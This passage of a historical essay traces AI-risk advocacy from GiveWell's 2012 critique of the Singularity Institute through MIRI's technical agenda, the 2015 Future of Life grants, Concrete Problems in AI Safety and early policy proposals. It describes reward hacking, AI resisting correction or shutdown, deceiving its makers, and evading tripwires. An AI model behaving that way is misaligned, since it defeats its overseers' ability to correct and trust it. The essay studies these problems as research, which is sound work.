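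The published notes support Karnofsky. They include several comments by Murray and report an email from Willey giving a more exact figure for the institute's receipts in 2009. Neither the comments nor the email concerns the statement that there were no immediate plans for more funding. Murray may have been a poor choice to speak about money, but the institute chose him, and two of its officers had the chance to correct him.

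The institute's position soon changed, though not in writing. In January 2012, Karnofsky wrote in a comment on GiveWell's blog that the institute's representatives had since implied that it could use more money, but had shown no interest in telling him specifically what they would do with it.

### Would a Friendly AI be safe?

In May 2012 Karnofsky explained at length why GiveWell still did not plan to recommend the institute. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* became LessWrong's most-upvoted post, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Holden Karnofsky*. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered in writing.

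Karnofsky (2012) began with the institute's proposed remedy. He imagined that the institute had built a superintelligence, written a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the argument. He put the chance of disaster after switching it on at more than 90%. The programmers might have coded their values wrongly, or coded them correctly without foreseeing the consequences. The machine might also have good goals but mistaken beliefs about the world. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, who pointed out that cryptographers, after decades of practice, still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong.

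In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), Muehlhauser, the institute's director, agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and added reasons of his own, including that the idea might be incoherent. He argued that the objection showed only that the theory could reduce the risk without removing it, which the institute had always said.

Whether that is an adequate reply depends on the alternatives. Suppose a superintelligence built without the theory would be fatal 99% of the time, and one built with it 91% of the time. If somebody is certain to switch one on, the theory is very valuable, because using it would prevent disaster in eight cases out of a hundred. But Karnofsky thought people could get most of the benefits from a safer kind of machine, and if so, a 91% chance of disaster is a reason to build neither superintelligence.

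### Google Maps and the planning machine

Karnofsky used Google Maps as an example of what he called a tool. It compares routes, scores them, and shows the driver the best one. The driver can ignore it, and nothing in the program's design would lead it to trick the driver into obeying. A tool calculates which action would best achieve some result, given a fixed set of data, and displays the answer, while an agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. He thought that nearly all software could run as a tool, that a highly intelligent tool would be far safer than an agent, and that it could help people work out how to build a safe agent later. It bothered him that the institute had hardly discussed the possibility.

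Yudkowsky replied in June that the idea sounds safe because it is described in English. Karnofsky had sketched a program that scores every possible action, but even Google Maps does not check every route. Yudkowsky argued that a machine that plans better than people must choose which plans to consider, and that for hard problems this would require original research. It must then explain a plan that may be far too complicated for its user. If it recommends a DNA sequence and says the resulting protein will cure cancer, no human can check that claim by looking at the sequence.

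Yudkowsky used a LessWrong reader's example of what could go wrong with the explanations. A patient asks the machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers that he will certainly die of it soon, so he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

The example works only if the machine chooses its answers by their effect on the person reading them, whereas Karnofsky's tool was supposed only to find a plan and describe it. But any description of a very complicated plan leaves most of it out, so the program has to choose what to include. Karnofsky had not explained how it would do this safely, so Yudkowsky had found a real gap. Yudkowsky had not shown that tools are as dangerous as agents, and he did not claim to have settled which was better.

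He also defended the institute's silence. Many people had proposed an obvious solution to dangerous AI, he wrote, and Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and Isaac Asimov had not chosen tools. He said that most software acts without human approval. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture, for example, and trading programs place orders faster than anyone could approve them. Finally, he argued that designing a safe tool would take the same specialists as designing a safe agent, so the institute's work would not be wasted in either case.

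Muehlhauser added that if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could still build an agent and destroy the world. Karnofsky had anticipated this argument. He thought that anyone reckless enough to release an agent for the sake of power would not bother to apply a theory of Friendliness, and that the appropriate response was "security measures" to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

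Such measures would almost certainly have involved governments, so both men had come close to a policy proposal, but neither developed one. When a reader asked why governments could not ban dangerous research, Muehlhauser answered, much as Yudkowsky and McGinnis had, that nobody could enforce a ban on work that needs only a few computers. He added that even a monitor on every computer would not help, because nobody could specify what it should look for before any dangerous AI existed. He did not mention Hibbard's idea of watching only the large computing facilities.

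### If no sudden jump comes

Karnofsky's remaining main objection was to the forecast. He thought the institute's theory would matter only if AI jumped suddenly from specialised programs to something vastly more intelligent than people in every way. He thought it more likely that specialised programs would keep improving and change the world so much that any theory from 2012 would be useless. The distinction between intelligent and Friendly AI might also disappear in practice, because programmers already judged products like Siri, Apple's voice assistant, by how helpful they were. He put the chance at over 90% that the institute's concept of Friendliness would prove irrelevant or meaningless.

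Muehlhauser replied that the case for worrying about AI did not depend on a sudden jump. He also thought Karnofsky had misunderstood what a Friendly AI team was for. He said the team would build expertise, including in which research was likely to remain useful as AI changed, rather than work blindly on one theory.

Although that made the institute's forecast easier to accept, it also made its offer harder to evaluate. Karnofsky noticed this at once. In a comment under *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, he wrote that an organisation with a narrow mission, such as analysing how to make an AI's goals provably safe without experiments, can say what it will deliver and when. Outsiders can then criticise the results and compare its qualifications with those of its rivals. An organisation that aims broadly to reduce the risks of AI gives donors much less to evaluate, so they have to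 trust its people.

### Trusting the people

Karnofsky gave several reasons for distrusting the institute. It had not won impressive endorsements, and its two most famous supporters, Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, seemed to him to disagree with it on important points. Its supporters claimed to be unusually rational but lacked the achievements to prove it. Its staff appeared to spend most of their time on blog posts, rationality training and popular books, although the institute's purpose was to develop Friendly AI. In 2009, someone had stolen $118,803 from it, or 22% of that year's $541,080 budget.

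The new management had already tried to address some of this. It had released a strategic plan and begun publishing monthly updates, and Karnofsky welcomed the greater openness. But he still found no clear measures by which the institute would let others judge it. The goals he saw were either very basic, like designing a new website, or very vague, like publishing more papers.

Muehlhauser conceded most of the complaints about management. He wrote that the institute had gone 11 years without a proper donor database, a strategic plan or sound bookkeeping, all of which he had found described in *Nonprofits for Dummies*. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had asked for their advice before. He added that a lack of money had not prevented many of these improvements. In July he was hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could audit the accounts, and he invited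 worried donors to earmark gifts for the audit.

A detailed budget would have answered very little of the 2012 critique. The complaints about missing measures and about the mismatch between the institute's purpose and its activities concerned its plans. The objections to Friendliness and the preference for tools concerned whether the remedy would work, which Kingdon calls technical feasibility. The doubt about a sudden jump concerned the problem, and the remaining criticisms concerned the team.

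### Giving on a tiny chance

Some supporters thought none of this mattered, because the stakes were so high that even a minute chance of success justified a donation. Karnofsky called this a form of "Pascal's Mugging", in which someone demands your money and promises an enormous reward that you don't believe in but can't quite rule out. The institute's representatives had told him in 2011 that they rejected the argument too.

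In the discussion under GiveWell's 2010 post, Karnofsky wrote that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths, or one death on average, if he trusted the figures. Nick Beckstead, who thought the risk worth paying to reduce, compared donating to voting. People consider it reasonable to vote even though a vote may have only one chance in 10 million of deciding an election. A donor with the same chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an average of seven lives in a population of 7 billion. Karnofsky replied that in the institute's case he had no basis for putting the probability above any particular level.

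An evaluator can estimate a project's chance of success only from something definite, such as a stated result, a method and people who have done similar work before. The institute's supporters were asking Karnofsky to make that estimate for a project whose theory did not yet exist. Karnofsky, who later changed his mind about much of this, already considered reducing threats to human survival fairly promising for philanthropy and intended to investigate it. In the meantime, he advised donors interested in existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something equally final) to put their money into a fund for it and wait for a better organisation.

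### Prices

On 1 June 2012, within a month of the critique, the institute published Muehlhauser's *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction*, which introduced a series of posts that would each outline "a concrete proposal, with cost estimates". Offers of this kind had been missing until then.

The largest priced item was a scholarly encyclopaedia of AI risk on the web, which the institute was still weighing up. Muehlhauser listed about 110 possible articles, most of which would contain research that existed only in people's heads and private documents. One of them was on regulation. He estimated the cost over two years as follows:

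| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 1,920 hours of staff time | $48,000 |
| Part-time researchers and writers working remotely, at $16,000 a month | $384,000 |
| Design, development and hosting | $30,000 |
| Total | $462,000 |

The total was nearly as much as the institute was spending per year when Karnofsky interviewed Murray. Muehlhauser expected the encyclopaedia to make the case for concern clearer and to save new researchers from reading hundreds of scattered articles and blog posts. The proposal had authors, a product and a price, but its only test of success was whether the articles existed. Kaj Sotala, later a co-author of the 2013 survey of responses to AI risk, said that he could not judge whether the proposal deserved funding without knowing what else the money could buy.

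Muehlhauser replied with a smaller example, a $20,000 grant the institute had already given the philosopher Rachael Briggs to write an introduction to timeless decision theory. The theory is Yudkowsky's account of how to choose rationally when others may be able to predict the choice. Briggs had to publish the paper in one of ten named journals. Muehlhauser suggested similar grants for other papers, such as one on learning people's preferences from inconsistent behaviour.

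This was the most complete fundable proposal the institute had produced up to then. Briggs would write one paper for $20,000, and the editors of a good journal would decide whether it was good enough to publish. An outsider could therefore check the result without trusting the institute. Publication would not show that the paper had made a dangerous AI any less likely, but no donor to basic research can be guaranteed that.

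Other posts in the series were less definite. In *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*, Muehlhauser proposed approaching leading scientists, including Shane Legg and Josh Tenenbaum, through conversations and introductory papers. In a comment on *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, one reader wrote that they saw no evidence that anyone likely to build an AI soon had decided not to. Someone replied that, according to Muehlhauser, Moshe Looks, who led Google's research on general AI, was now quite safety-conscious and supported the institute.

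The institute's central project remained the hardest for donors to fund. In *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, Muehlhauser called such a team a key part of the strategy but did not think it obvious that the institute should host one. He argued that preparing to host one would help in any case, because the institute would grow and attract capable people. A donor who paid for the preparations would therefore be strengthening the institute before it had decided whether to host the team.

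All these proposals were for private money. In a comment on the *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction* post, one reader said that people were not talking enough about the obvious need for large government funding, and that the Singularity Institute and similar groups should direct it. The reader named no sum or agency, but the idea resembled McGinnis's proposal from two years earlier.

Donors could instead give to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Nick Bostrom directed. An earmarked gift of roughly $200,000 could fund a two-year research post on machine intelligence, and the donor could then judge the results from that researcher's papers.

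### What the money paid for

Donors gave steadily without being offered detailed proposals. Willey put the institute's gross receipts for 2009 at $631,794 and expected the total for 2010 to be higher. In July 2012 Yudkowsky wrote that donations to the institute had not yet reached $2 million a year.

Some donors had therefore acted, which counts as uptake, but they were few and some were already close to the institute. It is also unclear to what extent they were paying for research on Friendliness. Karnofsky suspected that Thiel and Kurzweil might support the institute because they liked the Singularity Summit or ambitious technology in general. In 2011 the institute spent the money mainly on salaries and visiting fellows, who divided their time between theory, academic papers and recruiting supporters.

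The institute had still not learned to apply for grants when it changed its strategy in 2013. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a discussion that October in which Muehlhauser listed grant writing among several things he was trying out. Yudkowsky said his next task was to describe several open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps posting the first draft on Facebook.

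## Technical agendas that attracted grants, 2013 to 2016

In April 2013 the newly renamed Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave up most of its old activities. Its rationality training had become a separate organisation, and Singularity University had taken over the Singularity Summit. *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013) announced that the institute would put less effort into public outreach and shift its research to the mathematics of Friendly AI. MIRI doubted that more outreach would achieve much. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a new centre at Cambridge were also starting to tell the public about the same dangers, and they had more prestige than MIRI.

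MIRI chose mathematics largely because outsiders could work on it. Its strategy research, on how AI might develop and what people should do about it, often failed to interest academics. It crosses several disciplines, involves speculation, and depends on assumptions that many academics reject. A mathematician can work on a precisely stated problem without accepting those assumptions, and may want to "whether or not they think it's a socially important problem". When MIRI posted a draft result on its blog, Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and several other professional mathematicians commented within hours.

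Recruiting people through technical problems avoided years of persuasion, because a logician who liked puzzles about self-reference could start at once without ever forming an opinion about superintelligence. It was also cheap, as MIRI expected most of its workshops to have four to eight participants and cost about $5,000 each. The first, held with four people in November 2012, had produced a new way to assign probabilities to logical statements.

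The plan also restricted the choice of problems. For 2013, MIRI preferred problems that were already mathematical. It considered the extrapolation of human values, the core of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a philosophical problem that nobody yet knew how to state precisely, though it hoped to turn all such problems into mathematics eventually. Choosing problems because they appeal to mathematicians is risky, since the dangers of a real AI may come from other problems.

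### The Löbian obstacle

MIRI's main example of a well-defined problem was the Löbian obstacle, which arises when an AI has to decide whether to trust a successor that reasons the same way. Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant and opens a valve only if it has proved that doing so is safe. Its proofs use a fixed set of axioms and rules, T, which includes ordinary arithmetic. Now suppose the AI can hand control to a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.

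The AI cannot check in advance every valve that the successor might open. If it could, it would already know everything the successor was going to do, and the successor would be no more intelligent than itself. Researchers at MIRI called this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. The AI therefore has to reason in general terms:

1. The successor will open valve 7 only if T proves that opening it is safe.
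2. If T proves that opening valve 7 is safe, then opening it is safe.
3. So if the successor opens valve 7, that is safe.

The first line follows from the successor's design. T usually can't prove the second, even though it looks trivial. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a system like T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", it also proves S. The AI can therefore establish the second line only for valves that T can prove safe without that line.

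A consistent T also cannot prove that everything it proves is true. If it could, it would prove in particular "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent.

One workaround is to give the first AI a stronger system, consisting of T and an extra axiom that everything T proves is true. It can then trust a successor that uses T alone. But that successor cannot trust another one that uses T, so it would have to hand over to one with a weaker system. In 2010 the institute had wanted an AI's goals to survive about a million rewrites. An AI with a million such axioms stacked on top of one another could approve a chain of a million successors, but each would be able to prove a little less than the one before, which fits poorly with the idea of self-improvement.

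*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argued that using probabilities instead of proofs would not necessarily avoid these difficulties, since many of them also appear in early attempts to combine logic with probability. Researchers had found partial solutions in simplified cases. MIRI wanted something close to certainty partly because small risks accumulate over a long chain of rewrites. If each of a million rewrites carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous mistake, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

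In 2005 Hibbard had used Gödel's theorem to argue against trying to prove an AI's goals stable. The Löbian obstacle is a related result, but it is narrower than his objection because it blocks only one natural method of proof. Whether another method would work remains open, which makes the obstacle a good research problem. A logician can understand it in an afternoon and check a proposed solution without any view on when AI will become dangerous.

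### Fourteen technical problems

MIRI released its full agenda on 23 December 2014, according to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In it Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, two of its researchers, set out 14 technical problems and one philosophical one, in six areas:

- Realistic world models. Standard theory describes a learner that stands outside the world and exchanges signals with it, but a real AI runs on hardware inside the world. It also has to find its goals in its own picture of reality. If its makers define diamond as an arrangement of atoms, it must be able to recognise diamond in a model built on quantum physics.
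- Decision theory. A program that will certainly do one thing has to work out what would happen if it did another. Suppose it plays an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Ordinary causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed and recommends betrayal, although the two are bound to choose alike.
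- Logical uncertainty. Someone can know every part of a complicated machine and still not know which of two chutes a ball will come out of, because the calculation is too long. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what it knows.
- Vingean reflection. An AI has to judge a successor more intelligent than itself without predicting each of its actions. The Löbian obstacle belongs here.
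- Error tolerance. An AI should let people correct it or switch it off. One simplified version asks for an AI that obeys a shutdown button but has no reason to press the button itself or to stop anyone else from pressing it.
- Value learning. An AI would learn what people want from examples. If the examples label happy people as good, it might build simple machines that imitate happiness, so it has to notice what its examples leave unclear and ask.

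Some of these problems were old. In 2001, Yudkowsky had already tried to design an AI that accepts correction, the central problem of his *Creating Friendly AI*. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein warned that an AI which learns its values by observation would still resist changes to the framework it learns in, even a faulty one. They admitted that there was still no formal account of an AI that accepts correction.

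### The case for starting early

Soares and Fallenstein accepted that superintelligence might be a hundred years away. They compared their work to the theory of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could do it in principle, by searching the tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but a programmer who knows what a perfect search would do can judge a shortcut against it. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar ideal for general intelligence before anyone built the practical version.

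They looked for problems that people could start on immediately and that few others were studying. They left out program verification, which they thought crucial, because many computer scientists already worked on it. They also concentrated on problems that people could not safely leave to an early AI, because a machine with reasons to deceive its makers could not be trusted to help remove those reasons. They answered the objection that this work might prove irrelevant by saying that any work done in advance carries the same risk.

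A reader in the LessWrong discussion *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed. In his experience, even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Soares answered a similar question on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2015, soon after he became MIRI's executive director. He compared MIRI's position to that of Andrey Kolmogorov, who formalized probability theory. Nobody could have asked Kolmogorov to estimate the chance that his theory would be useful, because he was still working out what "chance" meant.

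The comparison partly supports the sceptical reader. Kolmogorov could check the axioms he published in 1933 against generations of probability calculations by gamblers, insurers and physicists, while MIRI had no superintelligence to observe.

Soares also admitted that a good theory of logical uncertainty would probably help people build advanced AI sooner. He said he would rather have ten years and systems with solid foundations than twenty years, with 19 spent on hacks and one on patches. That preference is reasonable if the ten years produce the foundations, but if they produce only part of the theory, AI may arrive sooner and be no safer.

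### A letter, a gift and a call for proposals

The largest sum yet offered for research on AI risk was announced within a month of the publication of MIRI's agenda. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit headed by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. It also organised an open letter calling for research to make AI more robust and beneficial. Leading AI researchers signed the letter, and *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) lists coverage by the BBC, the *Financial Times* and more than a dozen other outlets. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the number of signatures as 8,600.

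Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, drew up the accompanying list of research priorities with Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute. In its conclusion, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) firmly rejected the label "anti-AI", which critics had attached to the agenda. Like MIRI, the three addressed researchers rather than governments, but they could speak to AI researchers as colleagues, which Yudkowsky had never been able to do.

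On 15 January 2015, after the letter was published, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quoted his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". This public explanation does not prove his motive, and he had also attended the conference and already advised the Cambridge centre. But no one could have given that reason in 2012, when Karnofsky complained that the Singularity Institute lacked impressive endorsements.

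Soon afterwards, the institute published the priorities document alongside a call for proposals. The call offered $6 million of Musk's money, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $500,000 for up to three years. Applicants had until 1 March to send a short summary of their project, with a draft budget and the leader's CV. The priorities document listed topics, and applicants turned them into fundable proposals by adding people, sums and dates. The Singularity Institute had tried to write such proposals itself in a series of posts in 2012.

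### Thirty-seven projects

On 1 July the Future of Life Institute announced the results. According to Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, experts had reviewed almost 300 proposals and recommended 37 teams, who would share about $7 million over three years. The average was roughly $190,000 a team. The institute's own records differ slightly. The *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists over 300 applicants, and the institute's later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, lists a total of $6.5 million. The institute planned to spend Musk's other $4 million on whichever areas emerged as most promising, according to its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

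Part of the $7 million came from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making venture that GiveWell's staff helped to run. Three years earlier, Karnofsky had explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes how its staff came to support work on AI risk. A programme officer read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, a technical adviser, and they found that $6 million would leave several promising projects unfunded. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, enough to fund all the proposals that the review panel considered strongest.

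In 2015 a donor could calculate the funding shortfall by comparing project budgets with the money available. Nobody could have done this for the Singularity Institute in 2011, because it had no list of projects waiting for money.

Most of the money was for technical research, with the rest for fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy, according to CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre. The topics were much more varied than MIRI's agenda. They included:

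- three projects on how an AI could learn people's preferences by watching what they do;
- Fallenstein's project at MIRI on aligning superintelligent systems with human values;
- work by Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon University on AI systems that explain their decisions;
- a study of how to keep the economic effects of AI beneficial;
- a project on keeping weapons under "meaningful human control";
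- a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for research on AI policy.

The largest award was $1.5 million, as reported in Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015).

Deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI, was somewhat under-represented. GiveWell suspected that this was partly because of the grant terms. The organisers had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and the grants allowed no more than 15% for university overhead. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two rounds, but GiveWell did not learn why.

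Donors and researchers had both taken this up, the donors by paying and the researchers by committing working time. Some of it may have been existing work under a new name. GiveWell thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere, and someone who already studied how well a program estimates its own uncertainty could easily describe that as safety research. But in a 2017 review, Open Philanthropy credited the call with prompting researchers in neighbouring fields to consider how they might work on safety, and with making the subject more respectable.

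The call funded research on policy, but not efforts to persuade governments to adopt particular policies. GiveWell saw some risk that the attention drawn by AI safety work would provoke "counterproductive regulation", although it expected grants like this one to reduce that risk on balance. Yudkowsky had feared something similar in 2001. Soares was less worried. When a forum reader asked him in June 2015 what nobody was doing that somebody should be, he named policy work and international coordination.

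### A robot that cleans offices

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June 2016. Amodei was now at Google Brain, a Google research group, and his co-authors worked there, at the new laboratory OpenAI, at Stanford and at Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended, harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They thought that talk of superintelligence often led to imprecise speculation, and that people could discuss accidents usefully without mentioning superintelligence.

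"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its main example. For each of five problems, it suggests an experiment that researchers could run, or begin to build, with the methods of 2016.

| Problem | How the robot goes wrong | A first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route | Have a program move a block through a room of randomly placed vases, and see whether it learns to avoid them without instructions |
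| Reward hacking | It earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it shuts its eyes | Build simulated worlds in which a program can distort its own perception, and see whether it still does the real task |
| Scalable oversight | It can rarely ask whether a stray object is rubbish, so it throws away somebody's phone | Show a program its reward in only 10% of its attempts, and compare it with one that always sees the reward |
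| Safe exploration | It tries out a new way to mop and puts the wet mop in an electrical outlet | Build a set of toy worlds with different dangers that a clever program could predict |
| Distributional shift | It has learned to clean factory floors and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office | Train a speech recogniser on a standard set of recordings, and test whether it knows how unsure to be about noisy or accented speech |

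The remedies were mostly preliminary, as Amodei and colleagues acknowledged. To prevent side effects, a programmer might penalise a robot for every change to the room since it started work, but the robot would then have a reason to stop anyone else from moving a chair. A better baseline would be how the room would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is holding a heavy box. Another idea is to limit the robot's influence, measured by how precisely its choices control what happens. On that measure, a button that cuts off the electricity to a million homes gives the robot only one bit of influence, because it can only press the button or leave it alone.

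Reward hacking was at least as difficult. If a manager notices that a robot uses a lot of bleach when it cleans well, and rewards it for the amount it uses, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain. Hibbard's happiness requirement of 2003 fails in the same way. Amodei and colleagues listed ten partial defences, including the tripwires that Tallinn had suggested to Karnofsky in 2011. A tripwire is a loophole left in deliberately so that the program can be stopped if it takes advantage, but Amodei and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable program might recognise the trap and avoid it.

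"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" expressed more confidence that researchers could learn something by trying. It proposed testing scalable oversight first on standard exercises, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and expected success there. The next test would use Atari video games, in which the program would seldom receive its reward directly and would have to learn that the score on the screen predicts it. Later versions could let the program alter the displayed score without changing the real one, which would combine the oversight problem with reward hacking.

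### Who could start work, and with what

Both agendas cite an experiment in which two researchers used an evolutionary program to design an electronic oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead produced a radio that picked up the signal of a nearby computer. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that even extensive testing can't make a powerful AI trustworthy unless people also understand formally why it should behave well. Amodei and colleagues took the result as a sign that reward hacking is a general problem, and wanted experiments that would provoke it so that researchers could test solutions.

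That difference determined who could take part. Work on the Löbian obstacle needs almost no equipment, but it does need a strong background in logic, and MIRI thought a visiting fellowship was often the best way to catch up. In June 2015 MIRI had three researchers and a fourth about to join, and Soares said it was shorter of talent than of money. It had turned to mathematics two years earlier to attract outsiders, and some had attended workshops and helped to write papers. But Soares said he knew of nobody outside MIRI who was working on its central question, a theory of highly reliable advanced agents.

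A graduate student in machine learning could start on a problem from *Concrete Problems* with an ordinary computer, a published learning algorithm and an Atari simulator. Some of the suggested tests required new simulated worlds, but building those was normal work in the field. Students wanted projects of this kind. In its review of 2013, MIRI noted that graduate students were asking what they could write about superintelligence strategy, although experienced professors were not yet asking. It added that some supervisors would have welcomed ready-made project proposals.

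Progress was also easier to measure in experimental work than in MIRI's. A researcher can hide 90% of the rewards from a program and compare its final score with that of a program that is shown them all. The measures Soares listed for MIRI included papers, conference appearances, research associates and technical results by people outside MIRI, along with progress on the core problems, which he called "very fuzzy". A correct proof is more conclusive than any test score, but nobody could say how many proofs MIRI would need before a safe machine could be built.

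The test scores have a weakness that Amodei and colleagues had described. Once researchers or robots aim at a measure, it stops being a good measure. A program that avoids every vase in a simulated room may have learned only to avoid vases. Amodei and colleagues therefore wanted to vary the obstacles each time and eventually test the method on entirely new tasks.

| | MIRI's 2014 agenda | The 2015 call for proposals | *Concrete Problems*, 2016 |
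|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Anyone with the mathematical background | Named people in each team | Any machine-learning researcher |
| What they do | Solve one of 14 technical problems | Carry out the project they proposed | Run or build one of the suggested experiments |
| What it costs | Not stated | $6 million at first, with a budget for each project | Not stated, but the first tests need little more than a researcher's time |
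| How success is checked | Other specialists check the proofs and definitions | Yearly reports and publications | Comparison of test scores |

Judged by these four questions, only the call was a ready solution for a donor. *Concrete Problems* was very nearly a ready solution for a researcher. It gave no cost, but she could estimate one from her own working hours. MIRI's agenda was a ready solution for a much smaller group of people, and only for its more precise problems, such as the Löbian obstacle. None of the three would have helped a minister, except perhaps as a model for a public grant programme like the one McGinnis had proposed in 2010.

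### Whether the agendas came before the money

Soares and Fallenstein, who already worked at MIRI, finished its agenda more than three weeks before Musk's gift. Fallenstein then won one of the 2015 grants, and a longer list of topics for potential grantees included thanks to MIRI for its agenda. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records larger grants from Open Philanthropy in later years, of $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020.

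That order fits Kingdon's advice to have the solution ready early, but it doesn't show that the agenda brought in the money. Soares himself attributed the previous year's "huge wave of interest" to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and to the Future of Life Institute's work, including the Puerto Rico conference. With the agenda, MIRI had something definite to offer once others had drawn attention to the problem.

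The letter and the priorities document are more likely to have attracted money, because Musk cited the letter's signatories as his reason for giving and the call for proposals used the document. But the letter, the conference and the gift all came in the same month, and the same small group organised them and may have had the gift in mind when planning the letter.

*Concrete Problems* appeared when funding and researchers were already in place. Its authors had posts at universities and well-funded laboratories. Amodei had helped to review the 2015 grant applications, and Paul Christiano, another author, did part of his work on the paper with a grant from that competition. A donor who had read MIRI's agenda and wanted something closer to ordinary machine learning could therefore have pointed to the paper as a result of the grants. The paper probably still attracted more people, because it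 described work that machine-learning researchers could do with skills they already had.

Later publications continued to use the vocabulary of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a "landmark paper" and describes AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simulated test environments that includes a task on side effects, much like the experiments the 2016 paper had proposed. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the paper's five problems and cleaning robot to explain AI safety, but also cites a later survey that adds monitoring and the effects of AI on wider systems.

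MIRI's agenda, later retitled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, had one clear success in 2016, a theory of logical uncertainty called logical induction. That year MIRI also wrote a second agenda (Taylor et al., 2016), with eight research areas closer to ordinary machine learning. Neither agenda led to a method for building a safe superintelligence. MIRI's leaders eventually judged that technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and MIRI started a governance team in 2024.

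## The turn to policy proposals, 2017 to 2026

Academic work on how governments should handle advanced AI started, like MIRI's technical work, with a list of open questions. The political scientist Allan Dafoe drafted the list in July 2017 and finished version 1.0 in August 2018 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he directed the Centre for the Governance of AI. Dafoe (2018) reported in *AI Governance* that experts expected AI to outdo humans in strategically important fields within decades.

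*Governing the AI Revolution*, an announcement of a talk by Dafoe at CISAC, a Stanford security centre, summarises the programme. Researchers would first study what AI could do and its side effects, then which actors mattered and how they might avoid an arms race, and finally the options for governing AI worldwide. The announcement adds that "solutions are needed by an unknown, but plausibly impending, deadline", which is almost exactly Kingdon's problem. Dafoe did not claim to have those solutions. In a 2017 talk in Boston, he called for urgent research and expected that designing a global policy and getting it adopted would take much more work.

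A political scientist could have started on this agenda at once, but it contained no policy for a government to adopt. Donors funded the work, and in *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, which called the field "in its infancy", Dafoe thanked Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute. Dafoe wanted governments to act, unlike the Singularity Institute in 2001, but in 2018 even the specialists in policy didn't know what to ask for. Distrust of government therefore can't be the only reason why people who worried about AI wrote research agendas.

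### From questions to requests

Requests to hold AI back came later. In December 2022, Katja Grace asked in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* why people who feared the technology had hardly considered slowing it down. Three months later, the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter that asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter specified who should act and what they should do, but an inspector cannot measure whether a system is "more powerful than GPT-4" until it has been trained.

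President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting thresholds that an inspector could check. Companies had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and about any computing cluster able to perform 10^20 operations per second. Also in 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, under which states would ban AI development above an agreed amount of computing. It was written in treaty form, with a preamble and clauses, and the preamble called the risks at least as severe as those of nuclear war.

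### MIRI changes its priorities

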